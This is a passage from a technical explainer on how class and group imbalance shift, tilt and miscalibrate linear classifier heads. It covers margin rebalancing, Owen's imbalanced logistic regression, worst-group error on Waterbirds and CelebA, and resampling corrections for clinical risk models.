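Changing the intercept moves the boundary and removes most of the excess error. The remaining 6 points come from the weight vector's direction, which the intercept doesn't affect. The vector's cosine with the correct one is only 0.72.

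The cut-off scores also appear in real data. Lyu and colleagues trained heads to tell apart two types of immune cell from the activity of 2,000 genes (953 cells, 20% rare), dogs and deer from ResNet-18 embeddings (555 images, 10% rare), and positive and negative film reviews from BERT embeddings (6,377 reviews, 2% rare). In each case, the training scores looked like two normal curves cut off at the margins, the scores on new examples looked like full normal curves, and the rare class had the lower test accuracy. The image network had learned its embedding from balanced data, so the imbalance could only have affected the head. If the training data are not separable, the training scores shrink toward a margin without piling up on it, and the effect fades as $n/d$ grows. (The same distortion affects calibration.)

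**Margin rebalancing.** A common remedy requires rare training examples to lie at least $\tau$ times as far from the boundary as common ones. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for separable data, this changes only the intercept:

$$w(\tau) = w(1), \qquad b(\tau) = b(1) + \frac{\tau - 1}{\tau + 1}\,\kappa(1)$$

Along any direction, there is a gap between the closest examples of the two classes. The best direction is the one with the widest gap, whatever $\tau$ is, and $\tau$ only decides where in the gap the boundary goes. One can therefore add the correction after training, without retraining the head.

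When the rare share is small, the value of $\tau$ that minimises balanced error grows roughly like $\sqrt{1/\pi}$, so a class that is four times rarer needs about twice the $\tau$. This rule gives only the approximate size of $\tau$. In the simulation above, $\sqrt{1/0.15}$ is 2.6, but the optimum calculated from the equations is 4.4. With $\tau$ at 2.6, the error would be 14% for the rare class and 7% for the common class. Under severe imbalance, the midpoint between the classes can lie outside the gap, where no positive $\tau$ can reach it. An intercept chosen on held-out data can still move the boundary there.

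**When rebalancing helps.** Lyu and colleagues also analyse severe imbalance, letting the rare share shrink while the dimension, the dataset and the distance between the classes grow. Their conditions become simpler when written in terms of $n_r$, the number of rare training examples:

| Size of $d/n_r$ | Ordinary maximum-margin head | With a suitable $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Far below $\|\mu\|^2$ | Both errors approach 0 | Both errors approach 0 |
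| Far above $\|\mu\|^2$ but far below $\|\mu\|^4$ | Rare error approaches 100%, common error 0 | Both errors approach 0 |
| Far above $\|\mu\|^4$ | Balanced error at least 50% | Balanced error at least 50% |

A rough calculation shows where these limits come from. Suppose $w$ is the rare class's average training example minus the common class's, and each example's score is its dot product with $w$. The common class has so many examples that its average is almost exactly $-\mu$. The rare average still contains noise $e$ with a squared length of about $d/n_r$, so $w = 2\mu + e$. Scores for new examples centre on $-2\|\mu\|^2$ for the common class and $2\|\mu\|^2$ for the rare class. But the noise in $e$ comes from the rare training examples, so their scores centre on $2\|\mu\|^2 + d/n_r$. A boundary halfway between the common class and the rare training examples lies at $d/(2n_r)$, and most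 new rare examples fall on the wrong side of it once $d/n_r$ exceeds $4\|\mu\|^2$. They may still be well separated from the common class, in which case moving the boundary corrects most of these errors. When $d/n_r$ is large, however, the scores within each class have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d/n_r}$, and once that exceeds $\|\mu\|^2$ the classes overlap heavily.

For an embedding with 512 dimensions, class centres 4 standard deviations apart and 50 rare examples, this calculation gives an error of 29% for the rare class and 0.5% for the common class. Moving the boundary to the midpoint makes both errors 6%. With 500 rare examples, the errors are 3.5% for the rare class and 2% for the common class without moving the boundary.

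More data helps here if it includes more rare examples. Adding only common examples leaves the rare class in the same regime, because $d/n_r$ does not depend on their number.

Sometimes the main problem is the boundary's direction rather than its intercept. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies a high-dimensional case with imbalance so severe that the rare examples have almost no effect on the direction of the maximum-margin head, whose test error is at least one in eight. Class-weighted losses that fall more slowly than exponentially with distance from the boundary achieve a low error on the same data, because the weights still affect the head after it has separated the training set.

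### Losing the shape of the rare class

In the opposite case, the common class is so large that it surrounds the rare examples, and no head can separate the two. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, kept the rare examples fixed and let the number of common ones grow without limit. The intercept falls toward minus infinity, as expected from the frequency argument. The weight vector usually converges to a finite value that depends on the rare class only through its mean.

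The pulls and pushes from the section on supervised training explain why. If $p$ is the predicted probability that an example is rare, training stops when they balance:

$$\sum_{\text{rare}} (1 - p_i)\,x_i = \sum_{\text{common}} p_j\,x_j$$

With moderate imbalance, rare examples that the head already classifies confidently pull less than the difficult ones, so it matters where each of them lies. As the common class grows, $p$ approaches 0 everywhere. Every rare example then pulls with full strength, and the left side becomes the number of rare examples times their mean $\bar{x}_r$. On the right side, $p_j$ approaches $e^{w \cdot x_j + b}$. Dividing both sides by the total strength of the pulls, which equals that of the pushes, gives Owen's condition:

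$$\bar{x}_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[x\,e^{w \cdot x}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{w \cdot x}\right]}$$

where both averages run over the common class. In words, $w$ is the vector that reweights the common class so that its mean matches that of the rare class. For a normal common class with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, the solution is

$$w = \Sigma_c^{-1}(\bar{x}_r - \mu_c)$$

Suppose half of a rare class lies at −3 and half at +3, and the common class is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The rare mean is 0, so the slope is 0 and every example gets the same score. If 60% of the rare class lies at +3 instead, the rare mean and the slope are both 0.6, and the 40% at −3 get lower scores than almost all common examples. Imbalance only partly explains this failure, because a single threshold on a line can't pick out both ends without the middle at any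 class ratio.

A two-dimensional example isolates the effect better. Suppose the common class is centred at (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in both directions, and the rare class is centred at (2, 2) with variances of 0.25 and 9. The first coordinate separates the classes much better, because the rare class is so spread out along the second. Owen's limit still gives both coordinates equal weight, and a random rare example then scores higher than a random common one 88% of the time. The best linear direction gives the first coordinate eight times the weight of the second and raises this to 97%.

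Owen tested how much imbalance is needed for the limit to be a good approximation, using data on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a drug target. He replaced all 608 active compounds with copies of their average and refitted the model. The new scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones, at an imbalance ratio of only 48. However, the data had only six measurements per compound, far fewer than the hundreds of dimensions an embedding can have.

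The theorem requires that the common class not have very heavy tails and that it surround the rare mean, with some of its examples lying beyond that mean in every direction. In one case Owen gives, the common class is uniform between 0 and 1 and the rare examples lie at 0.5 and 2. Their mean, 1.25, is outside the common class, and the slope keeps growing as common examples are added, from 2.9 with ten of them to 9.5 with 100,000. When a head can separate the classes perfectly, the common training examples can't surround the rare mean, and the maximum-margin results apply instead.

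Even when both conditions hold, the fitted slope can need a very large number of common examples to get close to its limit. In *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Goldman and Zhang (2022) calculated the slope's variance around that limit. For a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 in the common class, it is about $e^{t^2}(1 + t^2)/N$, where $t$ is the number of standard deviations between the rare class's mean and the common one's, and $N$ is the number of common examples. Reducing the slope's standard deviation to 0.1 takes about 500 common examples if $t$ is 1, 27,000 if it is 2 and 8 million if it is 3. Owen's theorem is therefore most useful for rare classes that overlap heavily with the common one.

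Later work shows how general the problem is. *On the Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors* derives a similar limit for yes-or-no features, in which only the frequency of each feature in the rare class matters and the correlations between them drop out. If a rare disease shows itself through two symptoms that tend to occur together, the fitted weights no longer reflect that they do. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, prove that a broad class of losses has exactly the same limit as logistic regression. Losses whose penalty grows exponentially for badly misclassified rare examples are an exception. With normal classes, they lead to

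$$w = \left(\lambda\,\Sigma_r + (1 - \lambda)\,\Sigma_c\right)^{-1}(\mu_r - \mu_c)$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the rare class and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, depends on how fast the penalty grows. Logistic regression corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. The best direction in the two-dimensional example above corresponds to $\lambda = 1/2$, the value for the loss behind AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers.

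The limiting head is optimal for the distribution that, among all those with the rare class's mean, is hardest to tell from the common class. This makes it less likely to predict the rare class, so it tends to do better when false alarms must be few than when it has to catch nearly every rare case. Glasserman and Li found this pattern in mortgage data, where the task was to flag most of the loans that would default within two years. They also cite a proof that the usual penalties on the size of $w$ shrink $w$ to zero as the imbalance grows without limit.

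Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* that a larger sample of the rare class does not make the boundary reflect that class's shape. Even with unlimited data from both classes, a close stand-in for the logistic loss ignores the rare class's covariance as the rare share approaches zero. In a simulation with 200 rare examples and an imbalance ratio of 500, focal loss and two other losses proposed for imbalanced data gave the same line as the ordinary logistic loss. An exponential-type loss tilted the line toward the shape of the rare class.

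Adding nonlinear features is another way to keep the information, because their means can describe a distribution's shape. In the example with rare examples at −3 and +3, adding the absolute value $|x|$ as a second feature is enough, since it averages 3 in the rare class and about 0.8 in the common one. In *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores*, Kim and Park (2026) compute a score by matching means as in Owen's condition, but add 128 random nonlinear features. Combining this score with an ordinary classifier's score improved the ranking of rare examples on all 24 datasets they tried. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by a modest 0.034 on average.

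### Telling the causes apart

An auditor can't identify the cause of a shift from its size alone. In the simulation by Lyu and colleagues, the boundary moved 0.60 standard deviations toward the rare class, close to the 0.69 that the frequency formula predicts for classes that overlap as much as these did on new data. An auditor who saw only the test scores could easily attribute the whole shift to frequency, but the head had separated the training data and its boundary came from overfitting.

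If the head misclassifies rare training examples about as often as new ones, it isn't overfitting, and the frequency formula should predict the shift fairly well. If it classifies all the training examples correctly but fails on new ones, a histogram of their scores shows how many training examples lie at the margin. Many rare examples there suggest overfitting in many dimensions, while one or two isolated ones suggest that the shift comes from extreme examples, whose labels should be checked for errors.

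The auditor can then move the intercept on held-out data until both classes have the same error rate. The remaining error comes from overlap between the classes or from the direction of $w$. To check whether more rare examples would reduce it, the auditor can refit the head on half of the existing ones. A clear rise in the remaining error suggests that they would. If the error hardly changes, the auditor can train a small nonlinear classifier on the same frozen embedding to test whether the linear head has lost the shape of the rare class. If this classifier does much better on held-out data, and the linear head's misses cluster in one part of the rare class, the embedding contains information that the linear head isn't using.

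| Cause | Typical sign | Effect of more data in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Class frequency | Similar rare-class error on training and new examples | None |
| Extreme examples | No training errors, and a boundary that rests on very few examples | Shrinks slowly until the classes overlap, and then frequency takes over |
| Many dimensions | No training errors, and many rare examples exactly at the margin | Fades as the number of rare examples per dimension grows |
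| Lost shape | Misses concentrated in one part of the class, whatever the intercept | None |

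## Working out how the boundary tilts when a group is rare within every class

When classes are equally large but one kind of input is rare within each, the boundary usually tilts rather than shifts, because there is no rare class for it to move toward. It can tilt toward a feature that marks the group, because that feature helps predict the label in the training data. It can also settle at the angle that suits the common group when the label depends on different features in the rare group. Changing the intercept corrects neither problem, so an auditor has to distinguish a tilt from a shift.

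### A model with four groups

Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier that uses only the background gets most training images right. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* analyses a two-dimensional version of this situation.

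Let $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $a$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The embedding of an example is

$$x = (y\mu,\ a\psi) + \text{noise}$$

The first coordinate is the label direction and the second is the group direction. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The training set has $p$ examples of each matching combination (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land) and a much smaller number $m$ of each mismatched one. Each class and each background then has $p + m$ examples, so only the mismatched combinations are rare.

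By symmetry the boundary passes close to the origin, so what matters is the angle $\theta$ between the weight vector and the label direction. With $w = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the error rates on new examples are

$$\text{common error} = \Phi\bigl(-(\mu\cos\theta + \psi\sin\theta)\bigr), \qquad \text{rare error} = \Phi\bigl(-(\mu\cos\theta - \psi\sin\theta)\bigr)$$

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proves that the larger of these two errors is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where the head does not use the background.

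The maximum-margin head does not stay at $\theta = 0$. Let $E_p$ be the typical size of the largest of $p$ noise draws. The lowest-scoring training waterbird on water has a score of about $\mu\cos\theta + \psi\sin\theta - E_p$, and the lowest-scoring one on land about $\mu\cos\theta - \psi\sin\theta - E_m$. The smaller of these is the margin. With no tilt, it is the score of the waterbird on water, because the larger group has the more extreme outlier. Turning $w$ toward the group direction raises that score and lowers the other. The margin stops growing either when the two scores meet or when the first reaches its maximum, whichever happens at the smaller angle:

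$$\sin\theta = \min\left(\frac{E_p - E_m}{2\psi},\ \frac{\psi}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \psi^2}}\right)$$

The second value is the tilt that the head would have if the training set contained no mismatched birds at all.

With 10,000 examples in each large group and 100 in each small one, the extremes from the previous section are 3.85 and 2.51. If $\mu = 5$, the formula gives a tilt of 11 degrees for $\psi = 1$, 20 degrees for $\psi = 2$ and 10 degrees for $\psi = 4$. At $\psi = 1$, the head tilts as much as it would without the rare examples. At $\psi = 4$, the group marker is so strong that the mismatched birds would end up far on the wrong side of a tilted boundary, which limits the tilt.

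The harm is small in absolute terms, as with the shift toward a rare class. At $\psi = 2$, the tilt raises the rare group's error about 90-fold, but only from 0.3 to 27 per million.

The tails of the noise distribution affect the tilt through $E_p - E_m$. If the noise is uniform over a disc, both extremes lie near its edge and the tilt disappears as the groups grow. The paper proves that the head approaches the one it would have without the rare examples if the difference between the extremes exceeds $2\psi$ by a small allowance, and that it approaches the label direction if the difference becomes negligible compared with $\psi$. Discarding common examples until $p = m$ removes both the tilt and the shift.

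In the paper's experiments, refitting the head on equal numbers from each group raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Using only four directions of the embedding gave similar results, and histograms along those directions had tails. But both datasets also have unequal classes, so the gains don't measure the tilt alone.

### Larger tilts when the classes overlap

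When the head can't separate the classes, outliers matter little and the tilt comes from how frequent each group is. Suppose $\mu = 1$, $\psi = 2$ and 95% of each class has the matching background. A head fitted by least squares weights each coordinate by the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. The label direction gets a weight of 2/1 = 2. In the group direction, the class means are ±1.8 and the variance is 1.76, so the weight is 3.6/1.76 = 2.05. The head therefore relies slightly more on the background than on the bird, and the boundary tilts by 46 degrees.

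| Head | Error on matching birds | Error on mismatched birds | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Fitted to the data | 1.7% | 77% | 5.4% |

The fitted head makes about a third as many errors in total, so ordinary training favors it. A different intercept would not help, because waterbirds on land score too low and landbirds on water score too high, so any threshold that helps one group harms the other.

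A tilt and a shift can also occur together. In *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025), class imbalance increased a linear classifier's weight on an unintended feature.

A very small group can tilt the boundary by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows that a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the class has the same value in all $n$ examples of a rare class with probability $2^{1-n}$, if both values are equally common. Among 500 such independent features, about 31 would have the same value across five examples, and about one would across ten. The same calculation applies to the few sick patients in a rare group.

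### Whether larger models tilt more

Larger networks usually have lower average error, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that error on the worst group can rise as average error falls. They weighted each training example by the inverse of its group's frequency, so that all four groups counted equally. On CelebA, where blond men were the rarest group, they widened a ResNet-10 network up to 96-fold. On Waterbirds, they fitted heads to between 1 and 10,000 random nonlinear features of a frozen embedding.

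| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The small models could not fit all the training data, and their worst-group training errors were 12.4% and 17.7%. Because the loss weighted errors on rare examples more heavily, these models had to learn a rule that worked reasonably well for all four groups. A large model can instead memorise the rare examples by adding weight in directions where the noise of a single example stands out.

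Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. Their simulation had 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the rare combinations. The features that indicated the label were noisy enough to put about 16% of examples on the wrong side, while those that indicated the group were almost noiseless. A head that relies on the label features has to memorise at least about 480 examples, but one that relies on the group features has to memorise only the 300 rare ones. Each memorised example makes the weight vector longer, and maximum-margin training finds the shortest weight vector that fits all the data with a fixed margin, so the trained head relies on the group features.

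In this simulation, the worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for large ones. The weights did not prevent this increase because they lose their effect once the head separates the training data. When the groups were equally large, or the group features were noisy enough, larger models did better on the worst group.

This result does not hold in ordinary, unweighted training, where Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, so small models had no advantage. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested unweighted training more widely, with three families of image and text networks. Larger models were never worse for the worst group, and they were often better when pretrained on other data. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had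 a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size.

The treatment of class imbalance also affects whether larger models improve worst-group accuracy. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With a class-balancing method suited to the dataset, larger models gained up to 12 points of worst-group accuracy if they fitted all the training data, and up to 40 points if they did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew.

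Theoretical results on model size differ because they assume different kinds of groups. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, proved that larger models always improve predictions for the minority when the models use random nonlinear features. Their two groups have different rules but identical inputs, so the model cannot tell the groups apart from the inputs. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, gave the minority extra features that do not vary in the majority. The minority's error could then peak at particular model sizes, and some gaps between the groups remained however large the model became.

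In the largest survey so far, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 image-text models that classify images without further training. They used CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a second object can mislead the classifier. The rank correlation between a model's parameter count and its worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA but only 0.05 on UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons where only the size of the image network differed, the larger one was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet and 4.2 points worse on the worst group of UrbanCars, although worst-group accuracy improved in 12 comparisons and declined in 13. Training set size predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars.

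Across these studies, size is a poor predictor of tilt. The clearest warning sign is a model that fits all its training data and can use an easy group marker, particularly if its developers rely on weighting to protect the rare group.

### When the groups follow different rules

In the four-group model, one rule is right for everybody. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, study a model in which each group can have its own, which also covers groups that are rare in every class. The inputs form two round clouds, one per group, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. A linear rule for each group assigns the labels, and a single head has to learn from both. The model has these main settings:

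- the share of the data that comes from each group
- the variance of each group's cloud
- the similarity of the two rules, measured as the cosine of the angle between them
- the correlation between the label and the direction that separates the groups
- the number of examples per dimension, $n/d$

When $n$ and $d$ are both large, the head's accuracy on each group depends on only a few quantities, the most important being its overlaps with the group direction and with each group's rule. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived equations for these quantities with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. The method is not fully rigorous, but the results matched simulations.

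If both clouds are centred on the origin and neither the rules nor the head have an intercept, the formula for the error becomes very simple:

$$\text{error on a group} = \frac{\text{angle between the head and the group's rule}}{180°}$$

Suppose the two groups' rules are 30 degrees apart and the common group is so dominant that the head matches that group's rule exactly. The error is then zero for the common group and 17% for the rare one.

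Two groups can have similar rules and still differ in accuracy. Even when the rules were identical, so that one head could be perfect for both groups, the small group's accuracy was below 80% of the large group's over a wide range of settings. This happened when the label correlated with the group direction, as in the four-group model, and the gap was larger when data were scarce.

Even with half the data from each group, the group with the larger variance had lower accuracy. A group that supplied only 10% of the data could have the higher accuracy if its cloud was narrow enough. One reason is that a narrow cloud lying to one side of its own boundary contains mostly one label. If the centre is 0.5 from the boundary, 84% of the group has the same label at a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 60% at a standard deviation of 2. High accuracy on a narrow group can therefore hide poor accuracy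 on its less common label, so an auditor should check each label separately.

Groups also differ in variance in real embeddings. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, using the best class-balancing method for each, and measured the variance of each group's embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. Within each class, this variance was almost always larger for the rare group than for the common one.

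### When training on both groups helps the small one

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared training a separate head for each group with training one head on both, when the groups follow different rules and the small group makes up 10% of the data. Joint training gave the small group higher accuracy than training on its own examples, provided the rules were similar enough and the dataset was not too small. At intermediate sizes, even the large group benefited. With very little data, joint training overfitted, and the small group lost more accuracy than the large one. With abundant data, the large group no longer gained anything.

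Joint training can also help when one group has less reliable labels. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then flipped 5% of the red training labels and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for the two colours had clearly different error rates, while a single network trained on both had similar ones, because what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green. But they found that when the groups' rules differ, a single model can have a wider gap in error rates than separate models, even if the groups are equally represented. The effect was strongest when the model had more parameters than training examples and the number of features was close to the number of examples.

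The choice between a joint head and a separate head depends on which has the larger error for the small group. A joint head is off by roughly the angle between the groups' rules, while a separate head has error because it learns from few examples, and this second error is often larger than it seems.

### Testing for a tilt

The simplest test uses only the scores of examples held out from the head's training. The auditor applies the formulas for $\Delta$ and the shift from the previous section to each group separately, using both of its classes. In the example with a tilt of 46 degrees, birds on land score 1.4 standard deviations too low whatever their species, and birds on water score 1.4 too high. Opposite displacements suggest that the head uses the group marker. If the boundary had only shifted, both groups would be displaced in the same direction.

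| Scores in the rare group | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both classes displaced one way, while the common group is displaced the other way | The head uses a group marker |
| The classes are close together, but a head fitted to this group alone separates them | The head follows the common group's rule |
| The classes are close together under either head | The embedding doesn't separate them, or there are too few examples to fit a head |

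With $k$ new examples in each of the group's two classes, the standard error of the shift is about $1/\sqrt{2k}$ and that of $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{2/k}$. With 50 examples per class, these errors are 0.1 and 0.2, small enough to detect a displacement of 1.4 easily.

The auditor can also compare the head's direction with that of a head fitted to the rare group alone. This is much noisier. Suppose the rare group has $n$ examples, half in each class, with class centres $\Delta$ standard deviations apart in $d$ dimensions. If the weight vector is simply the difference between the two class averages, its angle $\varepsilon$ to the correct direction is given by

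$$\tan\varepsilon \approx \frac{2}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

For 512 dimensions and $\Delta = 4$, the angle is 39 degrees with 200 examples and still 14 degrees with 2,000. If an auditor fits a head to 200 rare examples and finds it 39 degrees away from the deployed head, the entire difference may therefore be noise.

Splitting the rare examples into two halves makes it possible to remove most of this noise. The auditor fits one head to each half, $w_1$ and $w_2$, using examples that the deployed head $w$ has not seen. Two such heads should point the same way, so the angle between them shows how noisy they are. An estimate of the true angle $\varphi$ between the deployed head and the rare group's rule is

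$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(s(w, w_1) + s(w, w_2)\bigr)}{\sqrt{s(w_1, w_2)}}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity. With 400 rare examples, each half has 200 and the expected similarity between the two heads is 0.61. If their average similarity to the deployed head is 0.68, the raw angle is 47 degrees, but the corrected one is 29.

Even the corrected estimate cannot detect small tilts. In this example, the standard error of $\cos\varphi$ is about 0.014 when the true angle is zero. Because the cosine hardly changes at small angles, this error hides tilts below about 14 degrees. With only 100 rare examples, the limit rises to about 27 degrees.

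Noise in the deployed head also widens the angle, whichever group the auditor compares it with. The auditor should therefore repeat the procedure many times with random samples of the common group, matched to the rare group in size and label mix. Only an angle outside the range of those results is evidence that the head fits the rare group worse.

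## Testing whether scores are as reliable for the rare group

A classifier's score can matter even when its prediction does not change. A doctor may order more tests for a patient with a 30% risk of disease than for one with a 5% risk, although the classifier predicts "healthy" for both. The 30% score is reliable only if about 30% of the patients who receive it are sick. A model can be calibrated in this sense across all patients even if its scores are far off for a small group.

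### Calibration within each group

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients an 80% chance of being sick, and 50 of them belong to a rare group. If 25 of those 50 and 775 of the other 950 are sick, then 800 of the 1,000 are sick, and the model looks perfectly calibrated at this score. But only half of the rare group is sick, so the model overstates their risk by 30 percentage points.

An auditor therefore has to test calibration separately for each group, on new data. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, define two measures that also work for a single group. Let $z$ be the logit of the predicted probability. The auditor fits two logistic regressions to the group's outcomes:

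$$\ln\frac{P(\text{sick})}{P(\text{healthy})} = a + z \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{P(\text{sick})}{P(\text{healthy})} = a' + b\,z$$

The calibration intercept $a$ should be 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average. If $a$ is −1, patients with a score of 80% have an actual risk of about 60%. The calibration slope $b$ should be 1, and a value below 1 means the predictions are too close to 0% or 100%. If $b$ is 0.5 and $a'$ is 0, patients with a score of 95% have an actual risk of 81%.

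The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is less suitable for comparing groups. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues point out in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024) that it depends on how common the outcome is. A model that predicts the group's average risk for everyone has a Brier score of 0.25 if half the group is sick, but 0.02 if 2% are.

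Another problem is that small samples inflate measures that sort people into bins by score and average the gap between predicted and observed risk. If 50 people are split into ten equal bins, each bin has five. If their risks are all near 50%, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap of about 19 percentage points. With 5,000 people, the gap is about 1.8 points. Comparing binned gaps across groups therefore requires equal-sized subsamples.

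### Calibration after margin rebalancing

Moving the decision boundary to the right place does not make the predicted probabilities accurate. Lyu and colleagues simulated maximum-margin heads with 100 training examples in 200 dimensions, chose the margin ratio $\tau$ that minimises balanced error, and converted the scores into probabilities. As the rare class got smaller, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies grew, and so did the Brier score. They proved the trend for the Brier score but showed it only in simulation for the gap.

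Their formulas suggest why this happens. With the best $\tau$, the boundary lies halfway between the two classes. A score of $s$ then gives predicted log-odds of $s$, but the actual log-odds are

$$2\rho\|\mu\|\,s + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the rare class's share and $\rho\|\mu\|$ the distance from the boundary to the centre of each class. In the earlier simulation with 15% rare examples, this distance was 1.26, which gives:

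| Score $s$ | Predicted probability of the rare class | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% |

When a boundary treats the classes equally, only 15% of the examples it scores at 50% belong to the rare class. In this model, the actual log-odds are a linear function of the score, so fitting $a'$ and $b$ on held-out data would completely correct the calibration, but not the weight vector's direction.

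Lyu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1. Ordinary training on separable data keeps lengthening the vector, which pushes the probabilities toward 0% and 100%. A deployed head is therefore more likely than the one in the table to have a slope below 1.

### Undoing the effect of resampling

Many developers balance the classes by discarding common examples or duplicating rare ones. If training keeps only a share $\beta$ of the common class, the odds of the rare class in the training data rise by a factor of $1/\beta$ at every point of the embedding. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, describe this as a warping of the probabilities. To undo it, one multiplies the predicted odds by $\beta$, which turns a score $s$ into

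$$p = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s + 1 - s}$$

If training kept 5% of the common class, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.025/0.525, or about 0.048, and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.31. On the logit scale, the correction adds $\ln\beta$, here −3.0, to every score, so the model still ranks patients in the same order. The same formula, with $\beta = 1/k$, applies if training included each rare example $k$ times or gave it $k$ times the weight in the loss.

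One correction may not work for every group. Suppose that 20% of a common group and 5% of a rare group are sick, and that the developer resamples the training data until half of each group is sick. If the embedding encodes each patient's group, the model's odds are 4 times too high for the common group and 19 times too high for the rare one. A score of 50% then means a risk of 20% in the common group and 5% in the rare one, so each group needs its own $\beta$.

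### Evidence from clinical prediction

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones. They trained logistic regression models on simulated patients after balancing the classes. If $R$ is the imbalance ratio, balancing should shift the calibration intercept by $-\ln R$, and the results are close to that:

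| Share of patients with the outcome | $-\ln R$ | Median calibration intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Refitting the intercept on the original training data brought the medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one setting where undersampling left about 50 patients for 24 predictors. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also lowered the slope, which refitting the intercept can't correct.

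They also predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data on 3,369 women, of whom 20% had a malignant tumour. Balancing did not improve the models' ability to rank malignant tumours above benign ones. At a threshold of 50%, logistic regression trained on the original data detected only 31% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the threshold to 19% raised the detection rate to around 70%, about as much as balancing did, with a similar increase in false alarms.

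The inflated risks could also lead to unnecessary surgery. In the balanced models, a score of 30% corresponds to an actual risk of about 9%. A doctor who refers patients above a 30% threshold is implicitly weighing the harm of a missed cancer against that of an unnecessary referral. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated that, under that weighting, referring every patient whom a balanced model scores above 30% would do more harm than good.

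The effects of balancing vary more among more flexible models. Carriero and colleagues compared six algorithms in 18 simulated settings. Balancing usually made the models overestimate risk, and refitting the intercept removed the average error but left the calibration slope unchanged. When 2% of patients had the outcome, support vector machines and random forests ranked patients better after balancing, but boosted trees ranked them worse. After recalibration, some of the random forests and support vector machines trained on balanced data were slightly better calibrated than those trained on the original data.

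The largest test on real patients gives little reason to balance by default. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it, by a median of 0.002 to 0.01. It worsened the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080.

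In their data on coronary artery disease, balancing moved the intercept of a logistic regression from 0.05 to about −2.1, almost exactly the $-\ln R$ of −2.08. A simple correction would fix most of that shift, but it would not fix an automatically built diabetes model in which SMOTE lowered the area under the curve from 0.84 to 0.73 and the slope from 0.98 to 0.17. Undersampling produced the one clear improvement, raising the area from 0.88 to 0.91 in a model of low blood sugar in intensive care, but it worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. That model was poorly calibrated even when trained on the original data, with a slope of only 0.11.

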